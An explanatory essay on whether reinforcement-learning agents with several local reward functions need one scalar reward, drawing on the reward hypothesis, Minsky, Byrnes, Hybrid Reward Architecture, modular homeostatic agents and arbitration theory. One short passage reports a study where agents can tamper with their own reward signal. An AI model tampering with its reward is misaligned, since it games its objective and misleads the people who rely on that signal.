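# Whether an agent with many local reward functions needs a single scalar reward

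## What is the single scalar reward that is in dispute?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step, the agent observes its situation and takes an action. One step later, it receives a new observation and a number called the reward. In the textbook version, the reward is a scalar, meaning one number rather than a list, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as it can over time. Many designs instead give separate parts of the agent, or separate kinds of situation, their own reward functions, and animal brains may work in a similar way. It is unclear what purpose a single reward for the whole agent serves in these cases.

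In a small example, a cleaning robot has a nearly flat battery and three time steps left before its owner comes home. It earns a reward of 4 for each step it spends sweeping and 0 for any other step. If it sweeps now, it earns 4, but the battery dies and it earns 0 on the other two steps. If it drives to its charging dock first, it earns 0 now and 4 on each of the next two steps.

The return is the sum of rewards from some point onward. Designers usually discount it by multiplying a reward one step away by a factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, docking first has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.84, compared with 4 for sweeping immediately. With γ = 0.5, the return from docking first drops to 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, so sweeping immediately is better. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the discount is also part of the goal.

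A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "dock when the battery is low, otherwise sweep". The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following some policy afterwards. Here, with γ = 0.9, docking has a Q-value of 6.84, which the robot has to estimate. In one common method, after each step, the robot moves its estimate part of the way toward a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. Suppose its estimate is 0 for docking and already 7.6 (4 + 0.9 × 4) for sweeping on a full battery. Docking gives a reward of 0, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84, and a robot that moves halfway there gets a new estimate of 3.42. The robot needs the reward to learn these estimates, but once they are good, it can choose the action with the largest Q-value without using the reward.

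### Two claims about reward

The case for a single scalar reward rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces to 2004. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total, over time, of a scalar signal that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among three implicit assumptions of the field.

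Bowling and colleagues state the reward hypothesis precisely enough to prove or disprove it. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles over those histories. The hypothesis holds if every such ranking has a matching reward function and discount, so that one policy ranks above another exactly when its expected discounted sum of rewards is larger over all long enough horizons. The discount can vary from step to step. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, a constant 1 gives a plain total, and an occasional 0 splits experience into separate episodes. Their answer depends on a few axioms about preferences, while Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that some natural tasks fit no scalar reward that depends only on the latest step.

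Two phrases in Sutton's formulation matter for the dispute about local rewards. Sutton writes that goals can be "thought of" as reward maximisation, which is a claim about description. A thermostat can be thought of as minimising a temperature error whether or not any component computes one. But he also calls the signal "received", which suggests that it is part of the machinery. Bowling and colleagues allow either that the agent can compute the reward from its own observations or that an outside observer supplies it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the designer, Alice, from the learning agent, Bob, so Alice's goal can differ from the number Bob learns from.

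*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposes the bolder hypothesis that intelligence, and every ability that belongs to it, can be understood as a means to the single end of collecting as much reward as possible. These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation. Even a trivial reward could call for many skills in a rich enough world. In one of the paper's examples, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote at length in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to understand tides, invent tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company.

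The reward hypothesis is about what goals are, whereas *Reward is Enough* is about where abilities come from. The two claims are closer if one accepts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which Sutton likes, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. An agent with a general ability to maximise reward is then intelligent "almost by definition", as Sutton told Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). When Hanson complained that the paper contained little about internal models, Sutton replied, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." This is a large concession for the present question, because it leaves open what happens inside the agent, including how many reward signals it uses.

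Silver and his co-authors anticipated the objection that agents have many goals. They wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. The cleaning robot could get one point for each unit of dirt it collects and five for each unit of charge it keeps, added into one total. They regard separate treatments of multiple objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues, who would keep the rewards apart as a vector, reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector of length one.

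### The objection

Much of the resistance to scalar reward comes from a feeling that it is undignified. Sutton's slides for the talk *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI* list the usual complaints that reward seems too small, "too reductive" and "too demeaning" for creatures who want to raise families or save the planet. The objection from local rewards is less emotional and harder to dismiss. Someone who raises it can accept that a single number can express any goal and still question what that number does in the agent.

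Suppose the cleaning robot has two modules, each learning from a local reward. The cleaning module receives 4 for each step of sweeping. The charging module receives 1 for each unit of charge that enters the battery and loses 1 for each unit used. A fixed rule gives the charging module control when the battery is below 20 per cent and the cleaning module control the rest of the time. Together, the modules and the rule fully determine how the robot acts. Someone then says that the robot also has a global reward.

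If that global reward is the sum of the two local ones, it is redundant. Anyone who has the local rewards can compute it, and an engineer could delete it from the code without changing how the robot moves. If it is something else, such as the owner's rating of the flat from 1 to 10, it has no effect on the robot, because neither module learns from it and the switching rule doesn't use it. Proving Sutton's hypothesis would not answer the objection that the global reward has no effect, because the proof would show only that a suitable reward exists.

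The weak point is the assumption that the local rewards already decide what the agent does. Multiplying every reward of the charging module by ten also multiplies its Q-values by ten, so their order stays the same and the module on its own learns the same policy. But the sum of the two rewards now gives charging ten times as much weight as before. Neither local reward specifies how much a unit of charge is worth in units of dirt. Nor does either specify the 20 per cent threshold, which somebody chose, presumably because it worked better, by some measure, than 5 or 60 per cent.

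### Three jobs for one number

"The global reward" can refer to a number with any of three purposes, and the strength of the objection to it depends on which one is meant.

One job of the single scalar reward is to be the training signal, the number from which the parts of the agent learn. Marvin Minsky described a choice between local and global schemes for handing out reward. The two-module robot doesn't need a single scalar for training, because each module learns only from its own reward, but an agent does need one if a single network learns from the total. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) sketches an agent of this second kind. Many measurable quantities could ground its reward, and a neural network would take in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and output one scalar. If the user wants to get fitter, the scalar might depend on heart rate,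 sleep and steps taken; if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might depend on exam scores. These are in effect local rewards, one for each request, but the agent learns from the single number the network outputs and would stop learning without it.

A global scalar can also serve as the decision scale, the common measure on which the agent compares options when it acts. The two-module robot has no such scale and doesn't need one, because its switching rule never lets the modules compete. If both modules instead proposed an action at every step and the robot took the proposal with the higher Q-value, its choice would depend on a common scale, even if no programmer had defined a global reward. For example, at 30 per cent charge the cleaning module might propose the kitchen floor, with a Q-value of 6, and the charging module the dock, with a Q-value of 3. The robot would clean. If the charging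 rewards were multiplied by ten, the dock's Q-value would be 30 and the robot would go to charge.

The decision scale can differ from the training signal even in an agent with one reward function. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how this happens in agents that plan ahead. Such an agent rates its plans with a learned value function, which estimates how good the outcome will be, and the reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug that would produce a large reward, because their learned values count against taking it and the reward has not yet changed those values. Evidence that a single reward trains an agent therefore does not establish that the agent weighs its options by that reward.

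The single number's remaining role is as an evaluation standard, the measure a designer uses to compare whole agents. The claim that the number is idle is least convincing here. Imagine that the cleaning module, in control at 25 per cent charge, sends the robot to a far bedroom for one more sweep worth 4, and that the detour uses 6 units of charge. The cleaning module has done the best it could by its own reward, but the two rewards sum to −2, and the robot would have done better to stay near the dock. The sum contains no information beyond the two rewards, but modules that each maximise their own reward do not necessarily maximise the sum, and a designer who looks at the total can see the loss. The designer might then raise the threshold to 40 per cent, in which case the total changes the robot's behaviour even though the robot never receives it.

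A designer could compare robots on both dirt collected and charge spent, then pick one without a formula. That choice may still commit the designer to a hidden single number, but this is a question about preferences that the cleaning robot example doesn't resolve.

Silver and Sutton's proposal uses numbers in two of these jobs. The scalar from the reward network trains the agent, and the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the reward network so that it picks and combines its signals better. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal, and add in a note that the feedback may be regarded as the agent's single overall reward. This overall reward acts slowly, by changing the number the agent learns from, and over a long enough period it may shape the agent's behaviour more than any other signal. Yet the dilemma would class it as "something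 else", which implies that it should have no effect on the agent.

### Fitness and the rewards of a lifetime

Arguments about *Reward is Enough* keep returning to reproductive fitness, which looks like a perfect natural example of a single scalar. Vamplew and colleagues report that *Reward is Enough* offers several candidates for a squirrel's reward, including survival time, reproductive success and the avoidance of pain. These candidates differ in kind. A squirrel feels pain many times in its life and can change its behavior the next day as a result, but its number of surviving young describes its whole life and never reaches it as a signal to learn from.

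Fitness determined which inborn drives survived, and animals learn from those drives. For example, an animal that dies in a fall learns nothing from it, but ancestors with some inborn fear of heights left more descendants. According to Byrnes, evolution has thus given animals a drive that penalises going near a cliff edge, which lets them learn flexible ways of staying safe without first falling.

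Vamplew and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that evolution optimises for one thing, reproductive fitness, but deny that the animals it produces do. A mammal has separate innate rewards for food, water, sex and company, but none for reproduction as such, which happens because animals pursue the others. In the terms used above, fitness is an evaluation standard, and hunger and pain supply training signals. The number of training signals cannot be inferred from the number of standards, or vice versa.

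The remaining dispute is about reward within the animal's own lifetime, and part of it is only about how to count. Vamplew and colleagues count many objectives, while Byrnes describes a human being as having one reward function with many terms, in which eating when hungry counts as good and pain and suffocation as bad. The lists of drives overlap a good deal. The two descriptions differ in substance only if it matters where the terms are combined. Something in the brain might combine them into one number before learning takes place, or different parts might learn from different terms and leave the conflict unresolved until the animal has to act.

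The hypothesis in *Reward is Enough* also depends on which reward is meant. If the squirrel's reward is reproductive success, the hypothesis is close to the claim that squirrels can see and remember because seeing and remembering helped their ancestors breed, which hardly any biologist would dispute. If the reward is a signal inside the squirrel, the hypothesis is a claim about how a brain learns, and experiments on brains can provide evidence against it.

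## What is gained by giving parts of an agent their own rewards?

The two-module cleaning robot learns without a global training signal, but it might learn worse than a robot that learns from the total. *Local Responsibility*, a section of Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), explores this choice through a story about a wholesale store. Alice, the owner, asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles wins a large order on good terms, but radios are in short supply and the firm can't deliver them. Alice has good grounds to punish Bill, who should have checked the stock, but it is less obvious what Charles deserves.

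Minsky's local scheme rewards each agent for helping with its supervisor's goal, so Charles earns a reward from Bill, his supervisor. The global scheme rewards agents only for helping with the top-level goal, so Charles gets nothing. Minsky expects the global scheme to learn more slowly, because agents will often learn nothing from an experience. Charles, for example, negotiated well but gets no encouragement to do so again. The global scheme is also harder to build, since something has to trace an unbroken chain of achieved subgoals from each agent up to the original goal.

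But the global scheme is more cautious, which Minsky thinks is appropriate when mistakes are very dangerous or there is plenty of time. After losing a few rewards, Charles might start checking the stock himself, and he couldn't excuse a bad sale by pointing to Bill's orders. The local scheme lets many parts improve at once, whether or not their goals serve the whole. Minsky doesn't choose between the schemes, but supposes that a mind has several such options and that some of its parts learn which one to use.

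He also doubts that learning only that the whole task went well is enough. A child building a tower of blocks might push one block aside to make room for another. If the child concluded from finishing the tower that pushing is useful in general, they would never build a second one. The child has to learn which subproblem the push solved.

### Parts that need opposite rewards

Minsky's two schemes differ in speed and caution. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a reply to *Reward is Enough*, Byrnes goes further and argues that two parts of one brain sometimes need opposite rewards for the same event.

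A songbird, for example, has to divide its time between practising its song and looking for food, and an inborn circuit in its brain scores each attempt at the song. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10, a beginner scores 1, and an hour of foraging brings a reward of 3. If an hour of singing brings a reward equal to the score, the beginner gets 1 for practising and 3 for foraging, so it forages and never improves. If singing instead brings 10 minus the score, the beginner gets 9 for practising, so it practises. But the circuit that shapes the notes receives the same reward, so a song that scores 8 brings only 2, and the bird learns to sing badly.

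One fix Byrnes considers is to reward improvement instead of quality, but a bird whose score rises from 1 to 1.1 in an hour gets only 0.1, so foraging is still more rewarding. Another is to reward the thought "I want to be able to sing well", which would require a genetic mechanism that can find this thought in a bird's brain, if birds have it at all. A third is to rewrite the bird's memories to make practice seem more pleasant, which would probably have side effects. Byrnes settles on two reward signals. The circuit that shapes the song gets the score, and the circuit that allots time gets 10 minus the score. The beginner then practises and improves until its score passes 7. Practice then gives the second circuit less than 3, and the bird goes to look for food.

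A single reward could be enough for a far-sighted bird. Suppose that 100 hours of practice at a score of 1 lead to a score of 8 from then on. With a discount of 0.99 per hour, singing has a return of about 356, compared with 300 for foraging forever, so rewarding good songs is enough to make practice worthwhile. With a discount of 0.98, the return is about 96 for singing and 150 for foraging, so the bird forages. But even the far-sighted bird has to know that practice will improve its score, and a beginner has no experience that would teach it this. Once the bird sings well, the same reward would keep it singing for 8 an hour instead of foraging. The birdsong argument is therefore about what a designer can feasibly build, and it doesn't prove that no single reward could work.

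Byrnes believes that real birds evolved the two-signal solution. He bases this on the neuroscience in an earlier post, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. In January 2023 he added a note to that post saying that it has "important errors" but also a good deal of truth. Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* reports that in young finches, dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, rises with the quality of the song for the bird's age but is also above its usual level whenever the bird sings. These recordings don't settle whether birds use two signals. The example's value as a design argument doesn't depend on the anatomy.

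### Parts that should not learn from reward

Another of Byrnes's cases, about perception, involves a hypothetical brain that responds to every very bad event by adjusting connections throughout the brain to make such events less likely. Ned, who has this brain, is camping in the outback when a scuttling noise wakes him. He opens his eyes and sees a huge spider coming straight at him. The resulting adjustments make camping in the outback less appealing to him, which is useful. But they also make him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and make his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes reduce alarming experiences, but the last two leave him in more danger.

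To avoid what he calls wishful thinking, Byrnes adopts a remedy from the researcher Abram Demski, who separates the part of an agent that chooses actions from the part that works out what is true. Only the part that chooses actions should learn to maximise reward. The other part can learn by predicting what it will see and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. Byrnes thinks that low-level sensory processing in the brain learns this way, and that the circuits that calculate reward hardly learn at all.

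Ned's case is an argument against sending one reward everywhere, but it doesn't support sending several. A visual system with its own local reward for seeing no spiders would go wrong in the same way, so perception needs a different kind of training signal.

Even a well-designed reward is not safe if the agent can interfere with it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives agents homeostatic rewards, which are rewards for keeping an internal variable near a target, and an extra action that tampers with the reward but does nothing for the task. The best policy tampers once or twice in each episode and still solves the task, but agents trained with PPO, a widely used method, failed to learn the task at all.

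### How much experience a global reward requires

Minsky had no proof that the global scheme learns more slowly, but one now exists for a simple setting. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) considers n cooperating learners, each of which chooses its own actions and has a local reward between 0 and 1. The global reward is the average of the local ones. The paper's main example is a city's traffic lights, but the same mathematics applies to the parts of a single agent.

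A very easy problem is enough for the proof. Each light has two settings, the right one earning 1 and the wrong one earning 0, and each trial lasts one step. A learner that sees every local reward can find all the right settings in two trials by putting every light on its first setting, then every light on its second, and noting which setting earned 1 at each light.

A learner that sees only the average gets one number per trial, and this number has only n + 1 possible values. After m trials, there are at most (n + 1)^m sequences of results it could have seen, so there are at most that many policies it could end up with. If the right settings are random, any particular policy has a chance of at most e^(−0.32n) of scoring 0.9 or more. The learner therefore needs enough trials for the number of possible policies to make up for the tiny chance that each one is good. To come within 0.05 of the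 best score, it needs at least

m ≥ (0.32n + log ¼) / log(n + 1)

trials in the worst case, with natural logarithms. This grows almost in proportion to n. Bagnell and Ng remark that a city with 100,000 traffic lights might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. The formula itself gives a minimum of about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years.

Researchers have shown that with local rewards, a number of trials proportional to log n can be enough for n parts to learn, even when the learners influence one another and a trial lasts many steps. This is possible because every trial provides information about every part. Adding parts increases the number of trials needed only because each part brings more estimates that could be wrong by chance. A few more trials keep that risk down, since going from a thousand parts to a million only doubles log n.

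This second result assumes that the learner knows which parts influence which, and that no part has more than a fixed number of neighbours. It also requires a way of exploring that tries every action in every local situation often enough, which Bagnell and Ng admit is a fairly strong assumption. The number of trials can rise steeply with the number of neighbours, so the result is of little use if every part affects every other. The learner needs less experience but not less computation, because it still has to find a good joint policy in the model it has estimated.

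Bagnell and Ng also tested local rewards on a simulated ring of computers, in which a failure makes neighbouring machines more likely to fail. They used REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a policy directly, without a model. With only neighbourhood rewards, it needed about the same number of examples at every size they tried, up to more than 100 machines. With the global reward, the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to the number of machines. But the local version isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole network. As with Charles, a learner that sees only its neighbourhood's rewards isn't penalised for causing trouble further away. This problem doesn't arise in the log n theorem, because the learner there uses the local rewards to estimate a model and then picks the policy with the best average across all parts.

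### Easier estimates

Separate rewards can also make each part's Q-values easier to learn. Harm van Seijen and colleagues designed the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) for this purpose in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). HRA splits the reward into components and gives each one its own head, an output branch of a neural network that estimates Q-values for that component alone. The agent adds up the heads' Q-values and takes the action with the largest sum.

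"Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning" first tested its method, HRA, on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit at the start of each episode. The agent got a reward of 1 for each fruit it ate and had up to 300 steps to eat all five. The paper compared HRA with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q-values. Both agents used the same network, with 110 inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads and a fixed final layer that combined the heads. The DQN's combined output was trained on the total reward, while each HRA head was trained on the reward from one fruit location.

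Van Seijen and colleagues tuned the step size and discount separately for each method, and HRA clearly outperformed the DQN. One possible reason is that each head has a simpler value to estimate. The total still to be collected depends on the agent's position and on which fruits remain, which makes up to 63,800 combinations. Each head's estimate depends only on the position and whether its own fruit is there, which makes 200. When the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs from each head, HRA improved further, but the DQN got worse with the same modified network. The drawback of these simpler estimates is that the summed Q-values lead to a good policy but generally not an optimal one.

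The second test was the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. HRA had a reward function for each pellet, fruit and ghost. The scores below come from games with the standard opening and games that begin at random points along a human player's route. A3C is a single-reward method that the experimenters ran on similar input, with the objects already extracted from the screen image.

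| Player | Standard start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with separated objects | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA also learned from about 150 million frames of play, compared with 800 million for A3C. Its large advantage may not come from local rewards alone, though, because HRA had a lot of other help. Its designers added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost and bonuses for exploration, and they had it learn close to 1,800 separate value functions for reaching particular places in the mazes. The A3C run shows that separating the objects on the screen was not enough by itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the reward. The fruit task is better evidence of that effect because it used identical networks.

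### One learner or four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests the same idea on an agent with bodily needs. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its four internal levels stand for things like water and sugar. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 at every step. The agent sees only the nine squares around it and has a single life of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its levels run down.

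One version of the agent was a single DQN with one reward for all four needs. The other had four smaller DQNs, one per need, each with its own reward, and chose actions by adding up their Q-values. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The experimenters used the discount that worked best for the single DQN in both versions, so any bias from this choice would favour the single DQN.

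The most surprising result was that the modular agent needed so little random exploration. A DQN normally starts by taking random actions and gradually takes fewer of them. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single DQN did better with longer phases, while the modular agent did about equally well with any length, and with almost no random exploration it matched or beat the best single DQNs. They suggest that actions serving one module's goal provide exploration for the others. For example, when the agent goes to water because of thirst, the hunger module also learns from what the agent finds there.

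Halfway through the agent's life, the experimenters fixed one of the four levels at 20, far outside the range the networks had seen. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single DQN let them drift and didn't clearly recover.

The formula for the single reward may explain part of this failure. The single DQN's reward at each step is the fall in D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), where each d is the distance of one level from its target. Each module's reward is the fall in its own d². Suppose water is 2 units short and everything else is on target. Fixing the shortage takes D from 4 to 0, so both the single DQN and the water module get 4. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 units off target, fixing the same shortage takes D from about 225.04 to 225, so the single DQN gets about 0.04 while the water module still gets 4. One stuck level therefore shrinks the single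 DQN's rewards for meeting the other three needs to almost nothing. A single reward based on the plain sum of the d² terms would avoid this problem, so the test doesn't show that four learners are more robust than one learner with a better reward formula.

The exploration result doesn't depend on the stuck level, although the two reward formulas also differ in that comparison. The later journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), repeated the comparison in various simulated environments. It again found that modular agents had built-in exploration and were robust to change, and they kept working well as the number of needs increased. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites both studies as evidence for keeping objectives separate, but concedes that having many drives doesn't refute the reward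 hypothesis, because a fixed formula like D can turn them into one scalar.

### What recent systems split

Recent systems often keep one network and split only the critic, the part that estimates future reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares separate critic heads with a single shared head on an image generator with three rewards. The separate heads did better on all three. The paper's explanation is that separate heads interfere with each other less and handle rewards on different scales better.

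*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also gives each reward component its own head, and uses the separate estimates to detect conflicts during training. When one component's update would work against that of a more important one, the method removes the conflicting part. A single total would hide such a conflict, because the two effects would already have partly cancelled out.

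*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) applies HRA to real robots, with one head for the overall task and one for grasping. According to the paper, HRA helps most when the bottleneck is estimating values rather than learning to interpret the input, and each reward component should depend on a small set of variables that the others mostly don't share. The fruit task fits this description well. A task in which every reward depends on the whole situation would gain much less from HRA.

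Large improvements are also possible without splitting the reward. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) splits the critic by parts of the action, such as separate controls that an agent operates at the same time. On one test task, this raised the final reward from 6.7 to between 82 and 89. The gain came from better credit assignment, which means estimating how much each part of an action contributed to the result. So an experiment that gives every part both its own reward and its own critic can't show how much of the benefit comes from the rewards.

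Local rewards can still leave the parts working against each other, as with Charles and the radios. *Optimas* (2025) addresses this in compound AI systems, which combine components such as language models and software tools. It gives each component a local reward and keeps these rewards aligned with the performance of the whole system, so each component can improve separately. The method beat strong alternatives on five real-world tasks. However, the designers still need a measure of how well the whole system performs.

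The case for local rewards concerns only the training signal. HRA and Dulberg's modular agent both chose actions by adding up their modules' Q-values, which puts the modules' preferences on a common scale. The experimenters also judged each whole agent by a single number, either points in Ms. Pac-Man or the average distance of the four bodily levels from their targets.

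## How are conflicts between local rewards settled?

Modules with separate rewards still share one body. The cleaning robot can't sweep the kitchen and drive to its dock in the same step, so it needs an arbitrator, a part that turns the modules' preferences into one action. Suppose its battery is at 30 per cent and it has three options, one of which is to sweep the hallway that leads to the dock. The modules have learned these Q-values:

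| Action | Cleaning module | Charging module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the kitchen | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sweep the hallway | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Drive to the dock | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A winner-take-all arbitrator selects one module, and the agent takes the action with that module's highest Q-value. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes two such rules. Top-Q selects the module with the highest Q-value for any action. The cleaning module's highest is 6 and the charging module's is 4, so the robot sweeps the kitchen. W-learning selects the module that would lose the most Q-value if another module chose the action. The cleaning module would lose 3 if the robot drove to the dock, while the charging module would lose 4 if the robot swept the kitchen, so the robot drives to the dock. Neither rule can pick the hallway, which has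 the largest summed Q-value but is not the top action for either module.

The Hybrid Reward Architecture and Dulberg's modular agent settled conflicts by adding their modules' Q-values. Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied this method in general form in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each module has its own reward function, learns separately and outputs a Q-value for every possible action. The arbitrator chooses the action with the largest sum of Q-values. If the modules output only their recommended actions, the arbitrator would have no information showing that the hallway is fairly good for both.

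### When Q-values add up

Adding works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Take any policy for the whole robot. The dirt rewards it can expect under that policy, plus the charge rewards it can expect under the same policy, equal the total it can expect. So if both modules use the same discount and evaluate the policy that the robot actually follows,

Q_cleaning(s, a) + Q_charging(s, a) = Q_total(s, a)

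for every situation s and action a, where Q_total is the Q-value for the summed reward.

The equation fails when the modules evaluate different policies, which happens under Q-learning, the most common learning method and the one used in the docking example. In Q-learning, the target for each of a module's estimates depends on the next action that is best by that module's own reward. The module therefore values every action as if it will control the agent from the next step onwards, which Gupta and colleagues call the "illusion of control". Another method, Sarsa, instead uses the next action the agent actually takes.

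The difference can leave an agent stuck. For example, an agent might be in a room with two exits, each one step away, where it can leave by either exit or wait. One module gets a reward of 1 if the agent leaves by the left exit, the other gets 1 if it leaves by the right exit, and the discount is 0.9. Under Q-learning, each module's estimate assumes that the agent will take that module's exit on the next step, so the value of waiting is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for each module, or 1.8 in total. Leaving by either exit is worth 1 to one module and 0 to the other, a total of 1. The agent therefore waits, and because the values are the same at every step, it waits forever.

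Under Sarsa, an agent that waits forever earns no reward for either module, so waiting is worth 0 to both and either exit is better. Waiting once and then going left is worth 0.9 to the left module and 0 to the right one. That is less than the 1 the agent gets by going left now, so it leaves at once.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call such a trap an attractor in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. If the exits are worth r₁ and r₂, the summed value of waiting is γ(r₁ + r₂), and the agent is stuck whenever this exceeds both r₁ and r₂. With γ = 0.9 and exits worth 1 and 0.8, waiting scores 1.62, more than either exit, so there is no tie for a coin toss to break. They compare the agent to Buridan's ass, but that donkey dies because of a tie, being equally hungry and thirsty and unable to choose between food and water.

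An agent can also get stuck while trying to move. Suppose it is against the south wall of a grid, with one fruit two steps to the north, one two steps to the east and one two steps to the west. Bumping into the wall leaves the agent where it is, which each module values at 0.9² = 0.81, for a sum of 2.43. A step towards any fruit takes the agent further from the other two, for a sum of 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.36. Bumping into the wall has the higher sum, so the agent does it indefinitely.

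Laroche and colleagues saw the same thing in Pac-Boy, a small version of Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and a module for each. With Q-learning modules and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made it play almost perfectly, because modules that give future rewards little weight don't overestimate the value of waiting by much. But they also give distant rewards very little value, so random noise in the reward signal masked all but the nearest fruit. Modules that evaluated the arbitrator's actual policy also played almost perfectly, with the discount factor still at 0.9. They did better than the modules with a discount factor of 0.4, even when the noise in their own reward signal had 100 times the variance.

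Another way to make the values consistent is to have every module assume that the agent will act at random from the next step on. The Hybrid Reward Architecture did this in Ms. Pac-Man. The modules all evaluate the same policy, so their values add up correctly, but the agent follows a different one. The assumption of random moves also makes the agent timid. It stays well away from ghosts and would avoid crossing a bridge. In Pac-Boy, an agent trained this way rarely ate all the fruit.

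Russell and Zimdars found that local Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy and local Q-learning doesn't. Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method, on the condition that every module receives the complete state. Meeting this condition means giving up some of the benefit of splitting a reward. The fruit modules of the Hybrid Reward Architecture were easier to train because each one received no information about the other fruits. Without that information, a module can't predict where the other fruits will draw the agent next, so it can't evaluate the agent's policy exactly. The guarantee from Laroche and colleagues doesn't hold in this case, though learning always converged in their experiments.

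When the Sarsa values are accurate, the robot behaves exactly like one that learned from the sum of the two rewards. The arbitrator adds predictions rather than rewards, so no part of the robot receives this global reward, and it doesn't appear in the code. But the robot still has a common decision scale, and the global reward correctly describes what it maximises.

### Modules that share no scale

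Adding also requires common units, since multiplying the charging module's rewards by ten would send the robot to the dock instead of the hallway. A team that writes all the modules can keep their units consistent. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, want programmers to be able to combine modules by different authors without rewriting them, but a reward of 10 in one module might then mean no more than a reward of 1 in another.

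They cite a proof from 2006 by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no arbitrator can avoid this problem without creating another. The proof concerns five properties that one would like an arbitrator to have:

- Universality: it can handle any set of modules, however their preferences conflict.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers the same action, it takes that action.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether it prefers the kitchen to the hallway depends only on how the modules compare those two, and not on what else is available.
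- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one module's Q-values by a positive number doesn't change its choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no single module always gets its way.

A majority vote has all five properties when there are two actions, apart from the need to break ties, but no arbitrator has them all when there are three or more. The proof builds on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* summarises it as showing that, except in the very simplest cases, no procedure for combining individual preferences meets a similar list of conditions.

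Scale invariance makes modules resemble voters. If the arbitrator can't use the size of a module's numbers, it can't tell when a choice matters more for charging than for cleaning. Simple majority voting can then produce a cycle. Suppose one module ranks the kitchen first, the hallway second and the dock third. A second ranks them hallway, dock, kitchen, and a third ranks them dock, kitchen, hallway. Two of the three rank the kitchen above the hallway, two rank the hallway above the dock, and two rank the dock above the kitchen, so wherever the robot goes, a majority ranks another place higher.

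A modular agent can still behave well, but its designer has to give up one of the five properties. Some are easy to give up. A robot whose modules all come from one team doesn't need scale invariance, so its arbitrator can add the modules' values together. Most robots don't need universality either, because their designers know which modules they will have.

### Giving every module an equal say

Rewards are hardest to put on a common scale when they express different moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers an agent whose designer is unsure whether to trust a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone's well-being, or a deontological one, which judges actions by rules such as "don't lie". Each theory supplies a reward function, but no agreed formula converts a broken rule into units of well-being. Ecoffet and Lehman propose that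 a theory's influence should depend on the designer's credence in it (how strongly the designer believes it is right), not on the size of its rewards.

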